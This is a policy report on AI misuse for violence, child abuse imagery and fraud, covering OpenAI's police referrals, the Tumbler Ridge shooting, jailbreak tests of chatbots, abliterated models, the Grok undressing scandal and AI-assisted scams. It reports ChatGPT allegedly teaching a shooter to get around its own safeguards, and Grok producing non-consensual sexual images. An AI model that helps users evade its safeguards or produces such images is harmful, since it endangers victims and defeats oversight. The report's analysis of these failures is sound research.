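OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the model should refuse to give instructions or planning help that would make violence easier, but can discuss violence factually or historically without the operational details. OpenAI also uses automated systems to scan for breaches of its rules. Some are classifiers, programs trained to sort text by type, and others compare files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. The company has also started tracking risk of self-harm and harm to others across whole conversations, and may later extend this method to biology or cybersecurity.

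A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange in context and can dismiss the alert, close the account or pass the case on. When OpenAI closes an account, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal. Investigators take on a small number of cases and assess the risk against set criteria, with help from mental health experts on the difficult ones. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

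| What OpenAI finds | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children |
| Imminent and credible risk to other people | The police |
| A teenager in acute distress | In rare cases, parents who have linked their account to the teenager's |
| Other violent or extremist use | Usually nobody; OpenAI closes the account |

Suicide risk and violence against others get different responses. In 2025 OpenAI directed suicidal users to crisis lines but, citing privacy, did not refer them to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

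OpenAI also reports child abuse far more often than it makes referrals to law enforcement. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American child protection centre in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. In the third quarter OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement. This roughly 300-fold difference is a poor measure of OpenAI's priorities, because software can recognise a known image, while assessing a threat takes human judgement. US law also requires companies to report child abuse material that they find, but largely leaves them to decide whether to report a threat to life.

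### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a teenager in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge for "furtherance of violent activities". The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that staff considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but saw no credible or imminent planning and closed the account instead. In February 2026 the 18-year-old killed eight people, five of them pupils aged 12 or 13, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured. The motive was unclear, so the attack may not have been extremist, but OpenAI's rules on violence are the same whether or not an attack is extremist.

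OpenAI discovered that the killer had used a second account only after her name became public, because its system for catching banned users had missed it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, and wrote that OpenAI would have referred the first account to the police under its current rules.

OpenAI had changed those rules "several months ago", probably before the shooting. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before staff could treat the risk as imminent. O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had closed under the earlier, stricter rules. If staff had reviewed them, they might have reported this one in time. It is much less certain that the police would have prevented the attack, as they already knew the teenager from earlier mental health contacts.

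In September a journalist at the magazine Mother Jones revealed some of the conversations. They showed that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). If so, the model's refusals failed as well as the referral rule. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California that month for failing to warn the police. The province also alleges that the company never delivered the reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

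### A lower bar for referrals

OpenAI tightened its rules again in October 2026. ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers even when they show no sign of violent intent. For all users, OpenAI is limiting detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks, including the equipment used, and comparisons that could add to an attacker's notoriety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

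The figure of more than 200 referrals dates from the same period. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new rules increased the number. They also do not know how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months after that.

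OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述"杀害前女友"计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relayed a USA Today report. In May 2026, federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. An officer who read them saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, though the file did not include ChatGPT's replies. The woman had also kept screenshots of his threats to her. The man pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation.

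In the other, a woman used Anthropic's Claude as a diary. Anthropic's safety systems flagged an entry, a reviewer judged it a credible threat, and the company told the police. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* reported that she faces a charge of making a written threat. Florida's law applies only if she made the threat in a way that let another person see it. A court may therefore have to decide whether a private chatbot conversation that company staff can read meets that condition. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two such referrals by Anthropic in six weeks and noted that the company had not published its threshold. Users therefore cannot know in advance what Anthropic will report to the police.

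### How readily chatbots help

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, tested twice in 2026 whether chatbots would refuse requests that someone preparing an attack might make. The researchers varied the reason the user gave for asking.

| | Pilot, July 2026 | Second edition, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 27 | 134 in the ranking |
| Size of the test | Nearly 2,500 responses | 627 questions |
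| Helped a user who stated a harmful purpose | 17% | Just under 2% |
| Helped a user who claimed to be a researcher | 42% | 16.9% |

The lower rates in October don't prove that chatbots improved, because the models and questions had changed. In both editions, chatbots were much more likely to answer users who claimed to be researchers. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) quotes the group's founder, Adam Hadley, on a model that refuses a declared terrorist but answers a declared researcher: "It has been made polite." Real researchers do ask such questions, so there is a reason for the pattern, but anyone can claim to be one.

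In the pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but helped with about two-thirds of those on avoiding detection, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. *Guardrails Under Test*, the article on the pilot, suggests that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected. It also reports that when answers were compared with ordinary web searches, 15 of the 27 models had given at least one answer on CBRN or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. This is evidence that some models offer more than a search engine would, which is relevant to OpenAI's requirement that a harm be net new.

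The October results look worse than they are, because a model could fail after refusing nearly every request. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. Three in five failed. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reported that only two passed, both Anthropic's, while those in between gave some useful advice but no complete answer. The test also didn't measure whether a person could act on the answers, and the laboratory trials in biology showed that what a model provides can differ greatly from what a person can do with it.

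Refusal rates have a similar weakness. ChatGPT refused 48% of requests, against 80% for other models, according to evidence to a British public inquiry reported in *Southport Inquiry*, from the news aggregator Head Topics. ChatGPT may answer a question in general terms and leave out the dangerous part, which a count of refusals would miss. In 15% of all responses in the pilot, however, the models warned that a request was dangerous and then answered it anyway.

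The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested chatbots more as a determined attacker would. In spring 2026, its investigators used common methods of bypassing safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two platforms to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four produced usable information in less than 12 hours, which the investigators checked through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* report found that the information was not new, but that the chatbots could turn it into a viable plan in hours instead of weeks or months.

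GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, so a beginner might have done worse. All four platforms detected problems and responded with measures such as refusals or account suspensions. In real use, such detection could have led a reviewer to the account, but only if the company was running the model.

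That protection disappears in "abliterated" models, which users have made by altering published weights to remove the model's ability to refuse. All 13 abliterated models in the October test failed. CBS News reported that one small Meta model scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. A self-described Nazi turned an abliterated model into a paid chatbot, which answered questions about explosives and biological toxins.

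### Plots in which attackers used AI

Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", linked to more than 70 deaths. Head Topics mentions three of them: a car bombing in Las Vegas in January 2025, a school stabbing in Finland in May, and an attack in Delhi in November. In the Finnish case, a 16-year-old allegedly got a map of the school from ChatGPT.

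The deaths happened in attacks where someone used AI, but AI did not necessarily cause them. The attackers could have found a school map or a video on explosives without a chatbot. To estimate AI's effect, investigators would need to work out which steps would have failed without it, and the tracker cannot do that. The tracker may also miss some plots that involved AI, because it can only count those in which somebody found and disclosed the AI's role.

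Organised groups seem to have used AI less than individuals have. Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted it for propaganda and planning, according to Heath, and Europol's 2025 terrorism report described generative AI as a propaganda tool. Yet apart from the Nazi chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism's October report found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it examined. Sceptical scholars argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists prefer cheap, simple tools. *Guardrails Under Test* largely agrees, but argues that an abliterated model on a private computer is such a tool.

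Company disclosures add little to the tracker's count. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's February threat report covered romance scammers, influence operations and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. Until OpenAI publishes its first Community Safety Report, the tracker probably provides the best available count.

### What British and American authorities do

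The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has a clearer order of priorities than the companies' policies. It lists "priority offences", which online services must take steps to prevent. Services must also remove illegal material once they know about it. Terrorism and child sexual abuse each have their own schedule, and a third schedule covers other crimes, including fraud, threats to kill, harassment, illegal weapon sales and intimate image abuse. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It can order a service to use approved technology to find illegal material only if the material involves terrorism or child sexual abuse.

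Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines. It covers chatbots that users make and share with one another, and a chatbot that searches the web may count as a search service. As passed in 2023, it did not cover private exchanges with other chatbots. In February 2026 ministers promised to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would address what a chatbot writes, but the Act requires companies to report only child sexual abuse material, and doesn't require them to tell the police about a planned attack. AISI's remit covers criminal misuse but, as Heath notes, doesn't mention extremism.

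The US government has moved away from prevention since 2025. That year the Department of Homeland Security cut staff at its centre for preventing targeted violence and cancelled about $18.5 million in grants for local programmes. In September 2025 President Trump told the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate organised political violence, singling out movements that call themselves anti-fascist. Investigators can pursue a person who has committed a crime, but prevention programmes also deal with people who have not, so a company worried about a user who has broken no law now has fewer places to seek help.

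CAISI's remit is too narrow to fill the gap. A proposed Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would require yearly threat assessments for Congress for six years, but Heath points out that it would place no duties on developers.

### Should frameworks cover violence of this kind?

The eight deaths and roughly 25 injuries at Tumbler Ridge are below the 50 casualties in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, and far below the thousands in OpenAI's. Seventy deaths across 30 plots average just over two per plot. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that speculative catastrophes take up attention and budgets while extremism, fraud and child exploitation do harm now. It draws on work by an organisation that would gain from a change in funding, and it gives no calculation for its claim that existential risks are very unlikely. But the deaths are real, and a threshold applied to each incident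 separately doesn't count their total.

A better reason for leaving violence out of the frameworks is that their tests don't suit it. OpenAI tests for new abilities, but models have long been able to suggest a target or explain how guards work. Models differ instead in their willingness to help, which Tech Against Terrorism tests with the safeguards on.

The group wants developers to withhold any new model that fails a common test. Its October standard would have held back most of the models it ranked, and no government is likely to accept that. A limit on the share of dangerous requests a model answers would be more practical, and companies could apply it before each release alongside their capability tests.

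### The cost of telling the police more

Wider reporting can give the police more names of innocent people than of attackers, because so few users plan attacks. In a hypothetical chatbot with 500 million users, 100 are planning an attack. Software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 100,000, or about 5,000 people, so about 98% of the flagged users are innocent. If human reviewers then clear 95% of the innocent users and miss no real planner, the police receive 340 names, 250 of them those of innocent people.

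Some of those 250 would be novelists or people in distress, and an armed visit can itself be dangerous. Others might stop confiding in a chatbot that had been steering them towards help. But the 90 are potential killers, and many people would accept a few hundred mistaken inquiries to stop them. The answer depends on what the police do with a name, since a quiet check is easier to justify than an arrest.

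The police also have limited time. A YouTube executive told the Southport Inquiry, which is examining the murder of three girls at a dance class in 2024, that officers would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removed, according to LBC's *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. YouTube has an interest in making this claim, and the inquiry's barrister sounded doubtful. But the Southport killer had been referred three times to Prevent, Britain's counter-radicalisation programme, and the inquiry found that he "could and should have been" stopped. The authorities had the warnings and failed to act on them, and more referrals from technology companies would not have fixed that.

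## Sexual abuse images and harm to children

Since 2025 the United States, the European Union and Britain have passed laws against sexual images made with AI. But the rules for frontier models rarely cover these images, and the harm they cause falls below the thresholds for deaths and damage in California and New York.

### How much there is

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child abuse images online and gets them removed. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos, 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Of these, 3,440 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reported that 2,230 of the videos were in the most extreme category under UK law.

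In the first half of 2026 the IWF confirmed another 6,310 still images, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That comparison overstates the trend a little, because 2025 was a low year for stills. If the 2025 total of 8,029 images and videos was a 14% increase, the 2024 total was about 7,000, nearly all of it stills. Stills must then have fallen by about a third in 2025, perhaps because offenders had moved to video. Even so, the IWF confirmed almost as many stills in the first six months of 2026 as in all of 2024.

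The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images of all kinds in 2025, of which 491, or about one in 640, contained realistic AI material, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The IWF can only count what its analysts find online, so its figures leave out anything offenders make and keep offline.

The American figures are much larger and harder to interpret. US companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), using a form with a single checkbox for "Generative AI". In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. After Bloomberg investigated, Pfefferkorn pointed out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that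 none of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image. Amazon had been scanning the data it used to train its models, and had ticked the box when a file seemed to match a known abuse image. By the time this was known, the sponsors of a Senate bill had cited the surge in their press release.

Most of the matches were wrong as well. Amazon had people check the 1,098,047 reports it filed this way in 2025, found that only 4,376 concerned real abuse material, and retracted the rest. In May 2026 NCMEC's *Generative AI* page still listed 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, with a note that 1.1 million came from Amazon and were of no use to investigators. NCMEC's revised total is just over 400,000, up from 67,000 in 2024.

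| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| An AI link, with too little detail to say what it was | More than 200,000 |
| Users who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool, with no text prompt in the report | More than 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and a prompt to try to make abuse material | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
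| Users who made or possessed AI abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

Only the 7,000 are clearly reports of finished AI images, but the count may also miss some AI images. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 reported files as AI-made, while the companies had labelled only about 11,000. That is still a tiny share of the files NCMEC receives from companies, which numbered 61.8 million in 2025 alone.

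NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI images in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Some offenders make a fake nude of a child who has refused to send a real one, then use it to blackmail the child. In Britain, a service that helps under-18s remove intimate images received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about pictures the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software.

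### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the images publicly, including some of children. When Grok generated an image of Musk in a bikini, he replied "perfect", according to the technology blog Techdirt. He later warned that people who made illegal material would face consequences.

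Estimates of the scale vary widely. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026) reported an estimate from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, of about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in December, or about 45,000 a month. The Record wrote of millions. Copyleaks may have measured before the peak, and the two sources may have counted different kinds of image.

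In January the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X and Grok, and California's attorney general began his own. Several countries restricted access to X. xAI announced measures to stop Grok from making pictures of people in minimal clothing. Police in the United States have since arrested several users, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. People depicted in the images are suing xAI, and in July xAI sued a user.

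xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice months earlier, but intimate images are not among the risks that the Code obliges every signatory to assess.

### What the new laws forbid

| Law | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Supplying AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or child abuse material; using AI for that purpose | Suppliers and professional users | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
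| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Publishing intimate images without consent, or threatening to; leaving them online more than 48 hours after a valid request | Anyone who publishes; platforms for users' content | Criminal penalties for publishers; $53,088 per violation for platforms |
| UK offences on abuse-image tools | Adapting an AI model to make child abuse material, or distributing such a model | Anyone | Five years in prison |

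The EU ban on sexual deepfakes took less than a year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position*, reported that member states added it to the AI Omnibus at the last minute in March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole package. Legislators reached a deal in May, and the ban has applied since 2 December. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) supported the change, arguing that existing EU law mainly dealt with the spread of such images on platforms. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament behind the ban, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it" instead of reprimanding platforms.

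Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an app built for nudification is illegal unless it reliably collects the consent of the person shown. A general image generator is illegal only if users can predictably and repeatedly get nudified images from it without significant technical changes, and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards, which might include refusal training, output filters and a way to report abuse. A supplier with good safeguards does not break the law if one user gets round them, but it must correct the fault.

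The ban would not cover many of the images that led to it. It covers exposed intimate parts and sexual activity but excludes partial nudity, so a fake photograph of a colleague in a bikini is still lawful under the AI Act. It also does not apply to most private users, because the act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal purposes. If a pupil uses an app to undress a classmate in a photograph, the EU can act against the app's supplier, but only national criminal law applies to the pupil.

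The maximum fine is more than double the maximum for a developer that fails to assess biological risks (€15 million or 3%). On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It made the request under its powers over large platforms, not under the new ban. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. The Commission will take comments on its draft guidelines until January 2027.

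The American law, the Take It Down Act, makes it an offence to publish a fake nude but not to make one and keep it. According to The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), prosecutors in a case over an AI image of an adult must show, among other things, that a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real one, that the person had not consented, and that publishing it caused harm or was meant to. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) reported that federal prosecutors were already using the law by July 2026.

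The duties on platforms began on 19 May 2026, when the FTC opened a website for complaints. The FTC soon warned 12 companies with "nudify" tools that they appeared to be breaking the law, so officials have found a way to use a law about publication against the makers of the tools.

Britain's offences apply at the earliest stage, to the person who adapts a model before anyone has made an image with it. They add to the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to act against abuse images, and to the work of AISI's criminal misuse team. But they don't require mainstream developers to make their models safer, and the IWF now wants Parliament to impose that requirement.

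### Chatbots and minors

None of these laws deals with what a chatbot tells a child about suicide. Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and families have brought similar claims against OpenAI and Google. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy. In December a buyer won the platform at auction, and the company said the accounts and data of under-18s would not be part of the sale.

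Deaths that follow long conversations with a chatbot are much harder for legislators to address than fake nudes, because a court has to decide what part the conversation played in the death and what the company should have noticed in it. Most changes so far have come from the companies, such as OpenAI's alerts to parents and its stricter limits for teenagers who ask about weapons.

Such rules work only if the company knows which users are teenagers. Suppose a service has 10 million users, a tenth of them under 18, and software that guesses correctly 95% of the time whether a user is under 18. It would treat 450,000 adults as children and 50,000 children as adults. Asking everyone for identity documents would reduce both kinds of error, but adults would then have to give up their anonymity to ask a chatbot about their health or their marriage. Age limits probably justify some errors and some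 loss of anonymity on services that simulate friendship or romance, but less clearly on a general assistant.

### Why discrimination went the other way

The regulation that banned nudification apps also postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, which include the main checks for bias. Systems already on the market before the new dates also get transitional relief, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The regulation lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but states that this does not create "any obligation" to do so.

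Sexual deepfakes and discrimination were probably treated differently because the victim of a fake nude can usually be named, while a rejected job applicant seldom learns that software was responsible. Existing law does not explain the difference, since discrimination and child abuse images were both illegal before chatbots. Women and girls make up 99% of deepfake victims, according to Euronews. Entrevue cites a German study that linked fifty members of the European Parliament to pornographic deepfakes, so some of the people who voted on the ban knew the problem at first hand.

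The Take It Down Act, which covers fake nudes, passed with overwhelming support from both parties, and Melania Trump campaigned for it, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. But the Trump administration dropped discrimination from its AI priorities. The EU could define the forbidden images by listing parts of the body, whereas showing that a recruitment tool discriminates requires comparing thousands of decisions and then arguing about which differences are unfair.

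Cost probably also made it easier to pass laws against nudification apps than against biased AI. Few respectable businesses lose money when a nudification app closes, whereas every company that sells AI for hiring or credit has to pay for bias checks. But how easily a harm can be legislated against is weak evidence of how much damage it does.

### Blocking too much, and what no company controls

Minnesota has passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick considers nudification apps indefensible and has no sympathy for Musk, but he thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. The EU's drafters were more careful, exempting medical images, virtual fitting rooms and art that does not realistically show an identifiable person. Even so, a supplier that could lose 7% of its turnover may block a lot of lawful nudity to be safe.

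Amazon's cautious scan of its training data flagged about 250 innocent files for every one that contained abuse material. Those errors did little harm because they only made the training set smaller, but a company that treated customers' family photographs the same way would wrongly accuse many parents. On its photo storage service, Amazon has people check each match, which is slower but much fairer.

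Some campaigners think the EU ban does too little to protect victims. In Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026), the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz objects that victims must prove they are identifiable in the image. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher, wants whoever created or shared the image to have to prove consent. The regulation partly does this for apps whose purpose is to make nude images, but not for general tools.

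Models with published weights are the hardest case, because an offender can use a home computer to train one on abuse images without any company being able to detect it. The EU regulation therefore requires less of developers who cannot correct a model after release, and does not hold them responsible when a user had to alter the model significantly to produce such images. Altering a model this way is a crime in Britain, but to enforce the law, police must first find the computer used.

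## Fraud and scams

Legislators have written new AI laws against fake nudes, but they have mostly left AI-assisted fraud to laws that don't mention AI. Americans reported losing $17.7 billion to online and other technology-based fraud in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It is much harder to work out how much of that money was stolen with the help of AI.

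### What AI changes at each step

Scammers once had to choose between sending one crude message to thousands of people and researching a few targets properly. AI can look up each person and write to them individually, so the second method now takes little work. Other criminals start from stolen data, and a threat report by Anthropic (2025) describes one who used AI to profile victims from data that malware had collected.

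AI also helps scammers overcome language barriers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims forced to work there. The operations specialise in "romance-baiting", in which a worker befriends or courts a stranger for weeks before the group steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their messages, translate them into languages such as Arabic and Spanish, and draft replies to victims.

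If a victim asks for proof that the person is real, the scammer can make a short video call with a swapped face. Scammers use voice cloning differently, to pose as a relative in trouble on the phone. Americans reported losing just over $5 million to such calls in 2025, a small sum for such a well-known scam.

Workers in scam compounds already handle dozens of chats each. Some groups were testing AI that answers several victims at once while one worker supervises.

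AI seems to help scammers least with moving the money. Chatbots can forge passports and payment confirmations, and Anthropic found a service that used AI to create false identities. But scammers still need bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets, and people to launder the proceeds.

### The losses, and how much involves AI

The FBI received just over a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. It also began marking complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million.

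| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonating officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
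| All complaints, including other types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The mark can be wrong in both directions. A victim of a fake "AI trading" fund might mention AI even if the criminals used none, while someone who trusted a well-written email cannot know that a chatbot wrote it. That may explain the low share for business email fraud, where a chatbot's writing is especially useful. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise how much AI is involved.

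The insiders' accounts suggest that AI is involved in a much larger share of losses. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion, more than a third of all reported losses, and the FBI attributes it largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia. If the 34 insiders are typical, AI played some part in most of that. But the compounds also use scripts and playbooks, and nobody has measured how much less they would steal without AI. The losses that AI has caused could therefore be higher or lower than $893 million.

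British figures also don't show how much fraud involves AI. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) estimates more than 4 million frauds against people in England and Wales in the year to September 2025, or 45% of all crime in the national survey. It puts the economic and social cost at £14.4 billion or more in 2023–24. Its chapter on the threat describes deepfakes, chatbots and voice cloning, but gives no figure for their share. City of London Police reported a 395% rise in AI-linked fraud, according to AMLP Forum's *Home Office launches a refreshed fraud strategy for 2026-2029*. Better recording may explain as much of that steep rise as changes in criminals' behaviour.

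The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, refers to an "online fraud epidemic" in *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the agency's assessment of online organised crime. According to Riehle's summary of the assessment, Europol expects autonomous AI to automate parts of the criminal process and greatly increase the scale of fraud.

### Experiments with AI-written scams

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared emails that tried to get people to click a link. Control emails got 12% of recipients to click, and emails by human experts got 54%. Emails that AI researched and wrote without help also got 54%, and those that a person had checked got 56%. AI matched the experts and was much quicker.

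In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on a link. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them careful. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written scams can work on older people but not that they work better than human-written ones.

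Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could win someone's trust over a week. They told 22 volunteers to expect WhatsApp chats with two people, but one partner was an AI agent. The agent made small typing errors, waited before answering and went offline at night. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI partner more.

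The difference is striking, but the experiment was small. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The two partners also recommended different apps. None of the three experiments asked anyone for money, and many people who would click a link or install an app would not make a bank transfer.

### Who does the work

AISI's 2025 remit includes fraud, but the White House Accord and the main company frameworks do not. Banks, police, consumer regulators, phone companies and online platforms do most of the work against fraud.

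The British fraud strategy has more than £250 million in funding for 2026 to 2029, more than the £165 million that the Treasury announced for biological defences in October 2026. Fraud is therefore a priority for the British government, but mainly outside AI policy. The funding is still modest, at about £1 a year for every £170 that fraud costs.

The largest single commitment the Home Office describes for disrupting fraud is £31 million for an Online Crime Centre, where police, intelligence agencies, banks and technology companies share data to block calls, freeze accounts and take down websites. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most customers who were tricked into making a payment. In the first year they returned £173 million, or 88% of the losses the scheme covers. The refund requirement gives banks a reason to stop suspicious transfers, whether a person or a chatbot arranged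 them.

Phone companies have blocked more than a billion scam texts since 2022. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove fraudulent posts, and the government expects further duties on paid advertisements in 2027. The Home Office is also testing ways to detect deepfakes. None of these measures imposes duties on chatbot developers.

American policy follows a similar division. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier AI barely covers fraud, but he has signed a separate order against cybercrime, fraud and foreign scam centres. The FBI tries to freeze transfers when victims report them quickly, and it estimates that one operation against cryptocurrency investment scams has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024. The FTC, which collects reports separately, recorded $7.9 billion in reported losses to investment scams in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older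 Americans. Some victims probably complain to both agencies, so the FBI and FTC totals cannot be added together.

In October 2025 the United States and Britain jointly imposed sanctions on the Prince Group, a network with scam centres in Cambodia, and Britain froze London properties worth more than £125 million. AML Intelligence reported that Europol has set up an EU Anti-Scam Platform to share intelligence and intercept stolen funds.

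### What AI companies have closed

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, a total that includes hackers and propagandists as well as scammers. The most recent included scam networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025).

In 2026 a lead from WhatsApp helped OpenAI find another network in Cambodia. Its members ran investment, romance, gambling and fake police scams at the same time. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) estimates that the network may have contacted hundreds of people, and notes that the scammers' messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars. Some users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and a few conversations mentioned escape attempts. OpenAI closed the accounts but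 did not publish their number.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes scams and fraud among its seven areas and describes a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had closed over a year, all for cyberattacks. Neither company's totals show how many scammers it has removed.

OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This is some evidence of benefit, but one scammer's conversation can produce messages for hundreds of people. Scammers are also hard to recognise because a friendly message looks innocent on its own. When Gressel and colleagues tested three popular content filters on romance-baiting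 conversations, the filters caught none of them for this reason.

### Does fraud deserve its low rank in frontier rules?

Most fraud losses are modest. Only 3% of British frauds in which the victim lost money involved a loss of £10,000 or more. Losses in American complaints that mention AI totaled $893 million over a full year, still less than the $1 billion threshold that California and New York set for a single incident.

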